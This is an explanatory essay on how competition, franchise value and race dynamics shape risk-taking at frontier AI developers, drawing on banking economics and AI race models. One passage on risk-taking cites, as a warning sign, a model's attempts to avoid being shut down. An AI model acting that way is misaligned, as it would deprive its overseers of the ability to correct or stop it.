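# Competitive Pressure and Risk-Taking at Frontier AI Developers

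## Why future profits can make a firm careful

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and some of their own executives say that the systems they build could do great harm. People disagree about whether the competition makes that harm more likely. According to a long-standing argument from the economics of banking, a firm that expects large profits in later years has a reason not to gamble with its survival, because it would lose those profits if it failed. If that is right, anything that reduces the expected profits, including competition, weakens the firm's reason to be careful.

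### The companies and how they earn money

California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review. The law places the heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose revenue (together with that of their affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised this threshold from $100 million to address objections to the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies above the threshold at roughly five to eight, including Meta and Microsoft as well as the three already named.

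Most of the money comes from selling access to models. Anthropic bills customers by how much they use its Claude models. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, which describes the prospectus the company filed before going public in November 2026. OpenAI also earns most of its revenue from businesses, according to its president, Greg Brockman, in the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). It also has about 100 million paying ChatGPT users, and it began selling advertising in the chatbot in February 2026. Unlike Anthropic, Google and Meta have large advertising businesses to fall back on.

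A developer pays for chips and data centres before it has a model to sell, and the model soon becomes outdated. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the same three months, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). So these two companies have yet to earn most of the profits that might make them careful.

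### What taking a risk means here

A developer can shorten the tests that show whether a new model would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It can release a model with weaker safeguards, such as looser filters on dangerous requests or fewer limits on who gets access, or use such a model internally, where outsiders are unlikely to notice. It can continue training after tests reveal warning signs, such as a model's attempts to avoid being shut down. It can also borrow heavily or sign long leases for computing power, counting on revenue it has not yet earned.

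The firm mainly gains time from the first three. Anthropic told investors, in a passage Yeni Şafak quotes, that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits. When a model earns most of its money within six months, saving a month on testing can be worth a lot.

These first three choices create *safety risk*, the danger of harm to other people. Heavy borrowing creates *financial risk*, the danger that the company becomes insolvent, meaning it cannot pay what it owes. Either can happen without the other. A developer might default on its data-centre leases even though its models have harmed nobody, or keep earning as before after one of its models seriously harms other people.

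Still, harm to others and harm to the firm can each lead to the other. Harm to others reaches the firm through lawsuits, customers and the cost of putting things right. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm its models cause. It already faces one suit, in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses it and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Problems with the product itself cost the firm less and are probably more common. According to a passage of the prospectus quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, abilities that come to light only after release could force the company to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense".

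But a company with large fixed bills has a reason to hurry. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, enough to cover the next year's payments, but the rest depends on future sales. Other firms are taking on similar burdens. SpaceX, which also builds AI models, agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). If revenue falls short, a firm in this position may have to choose between missing a payment and releasing a model before testing is finished.

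(A large reported loss is a poor guide to this danger. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but Khaleej Times attributes most of it to a rise in the value of bonds that convert into the company's shares. The company became more valuable and its accounts showed a loss.)

### Rents, franchise value and who bears the loss

In economics, a *rent* is profit above what a firm needs to keep its capital and staff in the business. Firms usually earn rents because rivals cannot fully match them. *Franchise value*, which banking economists also call charter value, is the present value of all the profits a firm expects to earn if it survives, so a firm that fails loses all of it.

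Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz give the standard treatment in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000). They describe a bank that takes deposits each period and invests them in one of two assets. The prudent asset pays a steady return. The gambling asset pays more if it succeeds and much less if it fails, and its average return is lower. A bank that used only its own money would never choose the gamble. But with deposits, the owners keep the winnings if the gamble succeeds, and if it fails the bank cannot repay its depositors, so they or their insurer take the loss. The threat of closure can hold the owners back, because a regulator closes any bank that cannot repay. The bank then loses its franchise value, which Hellmann and colleagues treat as intangible capital that can discourage gambling in the same way as having the owners' own money at stake.

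The temptation depends on *limited liability*, the legal rule that shareholders can lose only what they put into a company. If a company owes $50 billion and owns $10 billion, its creditors and victims divide the $10 billion, and the shareholders don't have to cover the remaining $40 billion. In *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)*, a teaching note for students at the University of Oslo, Bizzotto (2015) therefore makes limited liability a premise of the whole result.

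*Moral hazard* is the broader tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Limited liability is one source of it, and outside help is another. A *guarantee* is a third party's promise to pay a firm's obligations if the firm cannot, such as deposit insurance. A *backstop* is any arrangement or expectation that a government or another company will step in if a firm fails. Every guarantee is therefore a backstop, but a backstop may be only a widespread belief that help will come. Hellmann and colleagues note that some economists see little practical difference between countries with and without deposit insurance, because governments rescue banks in a crisis either way.

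### The care condition

The argument fits in one inequality. Suppose a careful firm earns a profit of *s* every year. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of one dollar of profit a year from now; if *d* is 0.9, next year's dollar counts for 90 cents. Staying careful for good is then worth

V = s + ds + d²s + … = s/(1 − d),

and this V is the firm's franchise value.

Now suppose the firm takes a risk for one year and then goes back to being careful. It expects to earn *r* this year, which is more than *s*. With probability *p* the risk destroys the business and there are no further profits. With probability 1 − *p* the firm is still there next year, with a future worth *dV* in today's money. The risky year therefore brings r + (1 − p)dV, against s + dV for staying careful. The careful course is at least as good when

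s + dV ≥ r + (1 − p)dV,

and taking (1 − p)dV and *s* from both sides leaves

**r − s ≤ p × d × V.**

This is the care condition. Its left side is the immediate gain from risk, and its right side is the franchise value that the firm can expect to lose by taking that risk. A firm that planned to take the same risk every year, for as long as it lasted, would face the same test, because its value would be r/(1 − d(1 − p)), which exceeds V only when the care condition fails. Hellmann and colleagues derive their own "no-gambling condition" in this second way. They write θ for the chance that the gamble succeeds, so their 1 − θ is the *p* used here.

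Suppose s = 10 and r = 14, in billions of dollars, with p = 0.1 and d = 0.9. Then V = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The expected loss from a risky year is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9, which exceeds the gain of 14 − 10 = 4, so the firm stays careful. Care throughout is worth 100, compared with 14 + 81 = 95 for one risky year followed by care and about 74 for risk every year.

With the other numbers held fixed, care stops being profitable if *p* falls below about 4.4 percent. It also stops being profitable if the owners' growing impatience pushes *d* below 0.8, because V then falls under 50 and the expected loss under 4. As *d* approaches 1, V grows without limit, and no finite gain in a single year would tempt the firm. Competition that lowered *s* would reduce V and therefore the expected loss. A rescue that let the owners keep part of V after a failure would also reduce the expected loss.

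The inequality leaves out harm to other people. The probability *p* is the chance that the risk destroys *the business*, which may be far smaller than the chance that it hurts somebody. If *p* is 0.04 in the example, the expected loss is 3.6 and the gain is still 4, so the firm does better by taking the risk, whether the accident would cost outsiders $1 billion or $10 trillion. A firm that meets the care condition has no financial reason to take this particular gamble, but it isn't necessarily safe.

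Unlike the firm in the example, real developers have profits that vary, and for some the current *s* is negative. This matters less than it seems, because the firm is risking its expected profits from next year onward, however uneven they may be. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, as Moran reports, only weeks after it had disclosed a quarterly operating loss. Failure can also be partial. A company that has to withdraw a model loses less than V, and that smaller loss, weighted by its probability, also belongs on the right-hand side.

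A harder problem is that nobody knows *p*. Banks can estimate their risks from long records of which loans went bad, but a developer may learn what its model can do only after releasing it. If it underestimates the danger, it will take risks that are against its own interest.

Finally, a firm may have aims other than money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long over training and release as safety requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was less reassured by the prospectus. His impression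 was that Anthropic would not slow the pace of development on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to get its models to improve their successors. The promise may hold anyway. The care condition covers only financial incentives, though Anthropic will find the promise easier to keep if doing so doesn't cost it too much.

### Where the four views disagree

Supporters of four views about competition and risk among AI developers dispute different parts of the inequality. On the first view, competition reduces V by eroding future profits until too little is left to protect. The second view concerns *r*. If the firm that gets ahead collects very large rents, those rents raise both the gain from risk and the value of surviving, and a bigger prize could make firms less careful. On the third view, customers leave a developer whose models prove dangerous, and the developer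 loses more when they have more rivals to choose from. The fourth view concerns how much of the harm the firm bears. A developer can lose no more than it owns and expects to earn, and a bad enough accident would cause other people far greater losses.

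## The view that competition makes developers reckless by eroding their profits

The idea that competition erodes the profits that keep firms careful began as an answer to a puzzle about American banks. The federal government insured their deposits for a fixed premium, however risky their loans, so from the start a bank could take more risk without paying more for insurance. Keeley (1988), in *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*, asked why major problems appeared only in the early 1980s, after the system had seemed to work remarkably well for most of its first fifty years.

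Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, pointed out that the usual account of deposit insurance ignored the value of a bank's charter, the licence to do business that it loses if it becomes insolvent. Once that loss is counted, extreme caution can be as profitable for a bank as extreme risk. The less a charter is worth, the more likely it is that risk will be more profitable. Deregulation was reducing the value of existing charters by making it easier for newcomers to enter banking, and Marcus warned that more banks might fail unless other policies compensated. Keeley (1990) applied this idea to the 1980s, using bank data to test the hypothesis that competition lowered charter values and that banks responded by taking on riskier assets and holding less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any.

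### What competition does to the care condition

The firm in the earlier example earned $10 billion in a careful year and $14 billion in a risky one, with a 10 percent chance that the risk would destroy it. Suppose rivals now force it to cut prices, so that it earns $4 billion in a careful year and $8 billion in a risky one. The gain from risk is still $4 billion, but V falls from $100 billion to $4 billion/(1 − 0.9) = $40 billion. The expected loss therefore falls from $9 billion to 0.1 × 0.9 × $40 billion = $3.6 billion, which is less than the gain, so the firm now does better by taking the risk.

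Taking the risk every year is worth about $42.1 billion to the owners, only slightly more than the $40 billion from staying careful for good. For the extra $2.1 billion, they accept about a 65 percent chance of collapse over ten years. With these numbers, the firm takes no risk as long as its careful profit stays above roughly $4.4 billion a year, and below that it gambles every year. A small further loss of profit can therefore change its behaviour greatly, which fits Marcus's point that the best policy may lie at either extreme.

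The example depends heavily on the assumption that competition takes the same $6 billion from the careful year and the risky one, which leaves the gain from risk unchanged. If competition had shrunk both profits by the same proportion, the risky year would bring in $5.6 billion, the gain would be $1.6 billion, and the firm would stay careful. So the argument needs some reason to think that the gain from risk shrinks by a smaller proportion than profits do, and there is a good one for banks.

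### How banks compete away their reason for care

In the model that Hellmann and colleagues built, the bank sets the interest rate it offers depositors before it chooses between the prudent and the gambling asset. Depositors have insurance, so they look only at the rate. (The economists report that their qualitative results also hold without deposit insurance.)

Suppose the prudent asset earns 10 cents on every dollar, while the gamble earns 14 cents with a probability of 90 percent and otherwise loses 50 cents, for an average of 7.6. The bank has no money of its own, and *d* is 0.9 as before. If it pays depositors 5 cents, a prudent bank keeps 5 cents a year, and its franchise is worth 50 cents for every dollar of deposits. Gambling would bring in 0.9 × (14 − 5) = 8.1 cents this year, a gain of 3.1, but the expected loss of franchise value is 0.1 × 0.9 × 50 = 4.5, so the bank chooses the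 prudent asset.

If competition pushes the deposit rate up to 8 cents, the prudent margin drops to 2 cents, the franchise to 20 cents and the expected loss to 1.8 cents. Gambling brings in 0.9 × (14 − 8) = 5.4 cents, a gain of 3.4 cents over the prudent margin. The gain is larger than before because a prudent bank pays the extra 3 cents for certain, while a gambling bank pays them only if it survives. The temptation doesn't shrink along with the profits because part of the gain comes at other people's expense. In this example, the bank switches to gambling once it has to pay depositors more than 6.4 cents.

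The rate that banks end up paying depends on how readily depositors move. Economists measure this by the elasticity of deposits, written ε, which is the percentage by which a bank's deposits grow when it raises its rate by one percent. If the prudent asset returns α, prudent banks without capital will settle on a deposit rate of

r = αε/(ε + 1).

An elasticity of 1 gives the 5 cents in the example, and an elasticity of 4 gives the 8 cents. As the elasticity grows without limit, the rate approaches the full 10 cents and the franchise value approaches zero. Hellmann and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently competitive market with no regulation beyond the threat of closure, the only equilibrium in which all banks behave alike is one where they all gamble. *Deposit Market Power and Bank Risk-Taking* (Li and Song, 2023) presents a model with the same logic, in which power over depositors raises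 a bank's franchise value and leads it to take less risk.

Banks can't easily hold back from this bidding. If a bank is indifferent between prudence and gambling while its rivals are prudent, gambling must earn it more this year to make up for the danger of losing the franchise. Each additional deposit is therefore worth more to the bank if it plans to gamble. It can offer a slightly higher rate than its rivals, draw away their depositors and gamble with more money. Hellmann and colleagues call this the market-stealing effect. The least careful bank is therefore the most eager bidder, and its careful rivals have to match its offer or lose business.

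### Why capital requirements may not be enough

Regulators around the world rely on capital requirements, which make a bank's owners put in more of their own money so that they share in the losses from a failed gamble. In the model, a high enough requirement stops the gambling, but it has a cost that earlier work had missed. Shareholders want a higher return than the bank's prudent assets earn, so each dollar of required capital reduces the bank's profit in every future year. This lowers the bank's franchise value and so weakens one of its reasons to be prudent.

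Which effect is larger depends on how expensive capital is and how patient the bank is. In the example above, a little extra capital raises the deposit rate at which the bank turns to gambling if shareholders require a return below about 18 percent, and lowers it if they require more. For a more patient bank, with *d* at 0.95, the threshold is about 14 percent. Patient banks lose the most from a permanent fall in profits, so a capital requirement is more likely to push them toward gambling. If all banks must raise capital at once, they also bid up its price, which makes gambling more likely still.

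Hellmann and colleagues therefore recommend a ceiling on deposit rates alongside a smaller capital requirement. The ceiling can be higher than the rate prudent banks would pay anyway, so that it constrains only a bank that wants to gamble and needs a higher rate to attract deposits. They also suggest a "speed limit" on how fast a bank may grow, to make gambling less profitable.

### The same argument outside banking

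This argument doesn't depend on deposits. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, reach a similar condition for an ordinary manufacturer whose customers can't judge quality before they buy. They assume that if a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and never buy from it again, which is as favourable to honesty as they can make that part of the situation. Otherwise they assume the worst, with no court to enforce the firm's promises and managers who place no value on honesty for its own sake.

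Klein and Leffler show that under perfect competition, the threat of losing every customer is not enough to keep a firm honest. The price just covers the cost of making the good product, so an honest firm earns nothing beyond that cost and loses nothing when its customers leave. It will therefore always cheat. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for high quality, so nobody supplies it. A firm keeps its promise of quality only if the price is far enough above cost that the future rents it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Cost here means what the firm could recover by leaving the business, so money sunk in equipment that nobody else can use adds to what a cheating firm would forfeit.

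The premium needed to keep a firm honest can be small when customers notice a cut in quality quickly, but it grows the longer they take. If cutting quality saves $3 on each unit, the interest rate is 5 percent per period, and buyers find out after one period, a premium of 15 cents a unit is enough, because 15 cents in every later period is worth $3 today. If buyers take ten periods to find out, the firm keeps the saving for ten periods before it loses the premium, so the premium has to be about $1.89. Both figures assume that a cheating firm sells no more units than an honest one.

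Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derives a premium from the same temptation to cut quality before buyers notice, but the premium also repays the seller for having built a reputation. A firm may earn no more than a normal return over its whole life, because it lost money while customers were learning to trust it, and still have a great deal to lose once they do. The argument therefore requires only that the profits still to come be large compared with what the firm could gain by cheating now, not that the firm earn "rents" over its whole life.

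### Carrying the argument over to AI

These papers are about banks and manufacturers, and the argument about AI developers is an extrapolation from them. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, concludes that more competition among developers makes things worse. But in its model, firms hurry because each new rival makes releasing first more attractive, not because competition lowers their later profits. The franchise-value argument holds for AI developers only if they expect rents, competition lowers those rents, a developer would lose them after a serious failure, and the people in charge care about profits years away.

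Expected rents are the easiest of these to accept. *Sources of Bank Charter Values*, a paper on American banks, traces charter value to two conditions: banks do something that other financial firms don't, and entry into banking is limited. It also allows for differences in efficiency between banks. Frontier developers hold no charter, but chips, data centres and scarce staff make entry expensive. Hellmann and colleagues allow for this kind of barrier, since in their account a newcomer enters only if it expects enough franchise value afterwards to cover the costs it can't recover. High enough sunk costs therefore protect existing firms' rents without any law. A developer can resell its chips, though perhaps at a loss, but it can't recover what it spent training a model that has since become outdated.

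Competition very probably lowers these rents, since customers who can switch between similar models will pay less for each of them. It is much less certain that competition leaves the gain from risk intact. Market-stealing could plausibly happen in AI, where a developer that skimps on testing can release a newer model a month earlier and take customers from a more careful rival, especially if switching is easy. But if rivals have driven prices close to cost, an extra month of sales brings in little profit, so the developer has less reason to rush as well as less reason to be careful. The argument is stronger where carelessness saves money, such as the cost of staff and computing for safety tests, because that saving is the same whatever customers pay. It is also stronger where creditors or the public would bear much of the loss, as depositors or their insurer do in the banking model.

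The banking model also assumes that punishment is very reliable, because the regulator inspects every balance sheet at the end of each period. AI developers face no such routine inspection. They would lose their future profits only if customers left, courts awarded ruinous damages or a government stepped in, and any of these might be partial or slow. In the earlier example, before competition, V is 100 and the gain from risk is 4. The firm will be careful only if it expects an accident to cost it at least 44 percent of its franchise value. If an accident would cost only 20 percent, the expected loss is 1.8, and the firm gambles even though it has large rents to protect. Protecting such a firm from competition wouldn't make it careful unless the protection were very generous.

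It also matters whether anyone can trace the harm to the firm that caused it. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't identify the maker of a bad product, the whole industry loses sales, and each firm has less reason to keep its quality up. The same problem would arise if an attacker used an unidentified AI model in a cyberattack.

Competition also raises how patient a firm must be to stay careful. Once its careful profits have fallen to $4 billion, the example firm stays careful only if *d* is at least 0.91, up from 0.8. Competition can also have the same effect as impatience. Suppose the firm still earns $10 billion a year but faces a 20 percent chance each year that a rival will overtake it and leave it with nothing, however careful it has been. A dollar of next year's profit is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 today. V falls to about $36 billion, the expected loss falls to $2.6 billion,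 and the firm gambles even though it has not cut its prices. This is a reason not to rely on large current profits as a safeguard in AI, where models go out of date within months. A firm that can expect to replace each of its own models with a better one is much safer than one that may miss a generation.

### Limits on entry, and whom they protect

Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to want fewer frontier developers. Hellmann and colleagues find that when there are fewer banks, those that remain earn more and have more to lose, much as they do when depositors are less willing to move. For AI, that would support licences that limit entry, or more lenient treatment of mergers between developers. However, Hellmann and colleagues consider entry limits imperfect because the remaining banks can still outbid one another for deposits. Similarly, three AI developers could still race each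 other on price and release dates. Hellmann and colleagues prefer the ceiling on deposit rates. Its closest counterpart in AI would be a minimum price for access to models, which would closely resemble a cartel if the developers set it among themselves.

Limits on entry make customers pay more, shelter whichever firms are already in the market, and give those firms a motive to exaggerate the danger from newcomers. A protected firm may also spend its extra profits on something other than safety. When American law capped deposit rates in the 1960s and 1970s, banks competed for depositors by giving away toasters, opening branches and advertising, which used up part of the profit the cap had created.

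Defenders of the view have some answers. Hellmann and colleagues expect banks to keep part of the protected profit, because each additional customer costs more to attract and a bank stops spending when the next one would no longer be profitable. Where entry is too cheap to preserve franchise value, they also propose charging newcomers a licence fee, which would let the government collect some of the value of the right to compete. On this view, protection discourages risk-taking only because a firm loses it on failure, so a licence that no government would dare to revoke would enrich its holder without making it more careful.

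Reducing the gain from risk may be a less expensive way to make a firm careful than protecting its profits. In the example with competition, the firm gambles because the gain of $4 billion exceeds the expected loss of $3.6 billion. Raising the profit it earns when careful by about $440 million a year would restore care, but at its customers' expense. A testing rule that cut the gain from risk by $400 million would also restore care, without protecting the firm from rivals. Hellmann and colleagues list direct supervision and restrictions on risky assets among the options. Corbae and Levine (2024) go further in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry*. In their model, more competition makes banks both more efficient and more fragile by market measures, but better governance and tighter limits on borrowing can avoid the fragility. They are more hopeful about such limits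 than Hellmann and colleagues are about capital requirements alone.

The best reply is that a regulator can enforce rules only on what it can observe. Hellmann and colleagues assume a regulator who sees a bank's losses afterwards but can't fully monitor its investments beforehand, and an AI regulator might be in a worse position. A developer can complete every step of a required test and still choose not to investigate an odd result, or use an unreleased model internally with weak safeguards. The prospect of losing future profits influences those choices too, as long as the firm believes the resulting harm would eventually affect it.

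## The view that the prize for winning drives the risk

The banks in the earlier examples already had the business they stood to lose. Frontier developers are still competing for most of theirs, and the one that gets ahead may earn far more than those behind it, which gives each developer a reason to move quickly. People who see AI development as a race are much less reassured by large future profits, because developers are hurrying to win those profits, and a bigger prize may give them a stronger reason to cut a month of testing.

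### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presented the first well-known mathematical model of the idea. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. Each competitor has a capability, meaning the speed at which it could work without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that everyone avoids disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*. If there is a disaster, they all get nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* calls *e* "enmity", but for companies it is the share of the first prize that a loser misses.

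Suppose the competitors know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance of avoiding disaster. Staying second is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up stays second if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, so the leader will be overtaken if it sets *s* above Δ/*e*.

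With a lead of 0.2 and a loser's prize of 20 percent of the winner's, *e* is 0.8 and the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If the loser gets 80 percent, the same lead allows complete safety. More competitors raise the risk because their capabilities are closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and *e* is 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 75 percent with two competitors and 87.5 percent with five.

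Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits. If the winner pledges half the prize to causes that every competitor values at 80 percent of winning, the winner's outcome in the example is worth 0.9 and the loser's 0.5. This narrower gap lets the leader raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.45. Bova and colleagues note that the part of the change that reduces both prizes in the same proportion does not affect anyone's behavior.

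### Two developers and two prizes

The same point holds in a simpler contest, where the choice is only whether to hurry. Two developers have even odds of winning. The winner will earn 100 and the loser 20, in billions of dollars, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. A careful developer expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. Haste adds 10 points to its odds, so it would expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 if nothing went wrong. If haste brings a probability *x* of disaster, it is worth 68 × (1 − x), and it pays as long as *x* is below 8/68, or about 11.8 percent. (This assumes that care is perfectly safe. If some danger exists anyway, *x* is the proportion by which haste reduces the chance of avoiding disaster.)

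If the loser gets 80, care is worth 90 and haste 92 before the risk, and the limit falls to 2/92, about 2.2 percent. Doubling both prizes changes neither limit. Writing W for the winner's prize, L for the loser's and *h* for the points that haste adds to the odds, haste pays when

x < h(W − L) / [(½ + h)W + (½ − h)L].

Multiplying W and L by the same number leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the result depends on the gap between the two prizes relative to their size, not on the level of profits. A larger prize for the winner alone does encourage haste. Raising that prize to 200 while the loser still gets 20 moves the limit to 14.1 percent, but no prize for the winner could move it past 16.7 percent.

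This is consistent with the care condition, under which a firm with more future profit is more careful, because the firm gains something different from the risk. In the care condition, it gained a sum of money this year, which stayed the same when later profits grew. Here it gains a better chance of getting the later profits, so the gain grows with them. Haste in AI probably brings both kinds of gain. If hurrying also saved the developer $2 billion in testing, its limit would be 14.7 percent. Doubling both prizes would lower that to 13.2 percent, so higher profits would make the developer slightly more careful. Raising only the loser's prize, to $80 billion, would lower the limit from 14.7 to 4.3 percent.

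The rival has the same choice. Suppose haste by either developer carries a 10 percent risk. If only one hurries, it expects 68 × 0.9 = 61.2, which is more than the 60 it would expect if both were careful. The careful developer then has a 40 percent chance of winning and expects 52 × 0.9 = 46.8. It does better by hurrying too, which restores even odds and leaves each developer expecting 60 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 48.6, over 11 less than if both had been careful.

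### How a rival's risk lowers one's own franchise value

The careful developer loses 5.2 because of its rival's risk, even if it does everything right. This part of its loss does not depend on its odds of winning. It comes from a *shared hazard*, a danger created by one developer that would also destroy the profits of the others.

Shared hazard reduces franchise value in the same way as the danger of being overtaken. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, with its franchise of $100 billion, faces a probability *q* each year that its rivals' conduct will cause a disaster that ends everybody's profits. The franchise is then worth

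V = s/(1 − d(1 − q)),

which at *q* = 10 percent is about $53 billion. The firm's own risky year threatened it with an expected loss of $9 billion, and now threatens it with about $4.3 billion, barely more than the $4 billion it would gain. Once *q* passes about 11 percent the firm gambles too. Three rivals that each run a 4 percent risk every year are enough to bring that about, even if they have not taken a single customer from it.

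In the contest with two prizes, by contrast, a fixed risk from the rival would not change the 11.8 percent limit. All the money comes after the danger has passed, so the rival's risk reduces the value of care and the value of haste by the same proportion. But a firm that collects its gain this year has the money before any disaster can happen, so recklessness by others most encourages the kinds of carelessness that pay immediately.

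### Racing for something with negative value

Three groups of economists and political scientists published formal models of such races in 2026, and they disagree about how far developers can restrain themselves. In one, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

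The more surprising result is that firms race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The value is positive below a critical number of firms and negative above it. Dziuda explains why they still race in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

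Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Five equal firms race to build AGI, and success is worth 100 to the winner. AGI brings a 70 percent chance of disaster, in which each firm loses 50 whether it competed or not. The winner expects 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5. A firm that drops out while the others continue expects −35. A firm that stays in expects −29, because its one-in-five chance of winning adds 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6. Each firm therefore does better by staying in, even though all five would be better off if nobody raced.

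On this account, an executive can warn about AI, build it, and ask for regulation without contradiction. Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to keep pace. In the model, a single firm also has some influence, since its rivals should slow down if it convincingly commits to moving more slowly. The model offers less support for blanket limits on computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of competitors. With few competitors, extra resources may make development safer because firms spend part of them on safety.

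A negative value is hard to reconcile with a company that has limited liability and cares only about profit. It is more plausible for executives who expect to suffer in the disaster themselves. The result about fragmentation also assumes a fixed pool of resources, while a real entrant such as SpaceX brings its own chips and money. And the firms in the model choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival that slows down.

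### When restraint can hold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier", and they ask when firms that care only about profit would do so without government intervention.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time. The risk grows with the firm's distance past the threshold or, in the simplest version of the model, is the same at any distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms'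 profits.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If both advance together, each firm's profits grow at α − β. Multiplying every profit by ten would not change the comparison, which depends only on these growth rates.

In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. A firm at full speed then gains half a unit more capability per unit of time than one that stays level with the threshold. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 than if both hold back. If a leading firm holds back alone, it gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth, because it loses its own progress while its rival's continues. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two figures with the "effective hazard", a constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under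 the actual, possibly rising, danger.

- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, or (1 − g)(α − β) in general, both firms race. Permanent restraint can't last, since either firm would do better by racing whatever the other did.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are possible. Each firm holds back if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If it is above 1, or (1 − g)α, restraint still works but racing by both does not, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never will.

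In the middle range, both firms prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, which has an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if the rival then keeps racing. It would have had 0.3448 by racing from the start.

Unexpectedly, joint restraint becomes possible at a smaller hazard when a rival's progress hurts firms more (a higher β), because they then gain less by advancing together, which lowers the first cutoff. This is clearest when the hazard is constant, since otherwise β also affects the effective hazard. A higher β doesn't lower the second cutoff, so it gives neither firm a better reason to slow down alone. Faster safety research and more patient owners also favour restraint, and patience has the same effect in the franchise-value argument.

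Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each firm can see exactly how capable the other is, and suppose instead that a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A firm that stops holding back can now build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. The firms can still sustain restraint under any delay when danger is high, but only under a short enough delay when danger is moderate. Outside evaluators who report on internal models would shorten the delay and so make restraint possible in more cases. Armstrong and colleagues had found that knowing more about one's position can increase the risk, but the competitors in their model choose only once, so none can use the information to punish a rival that speeds up.

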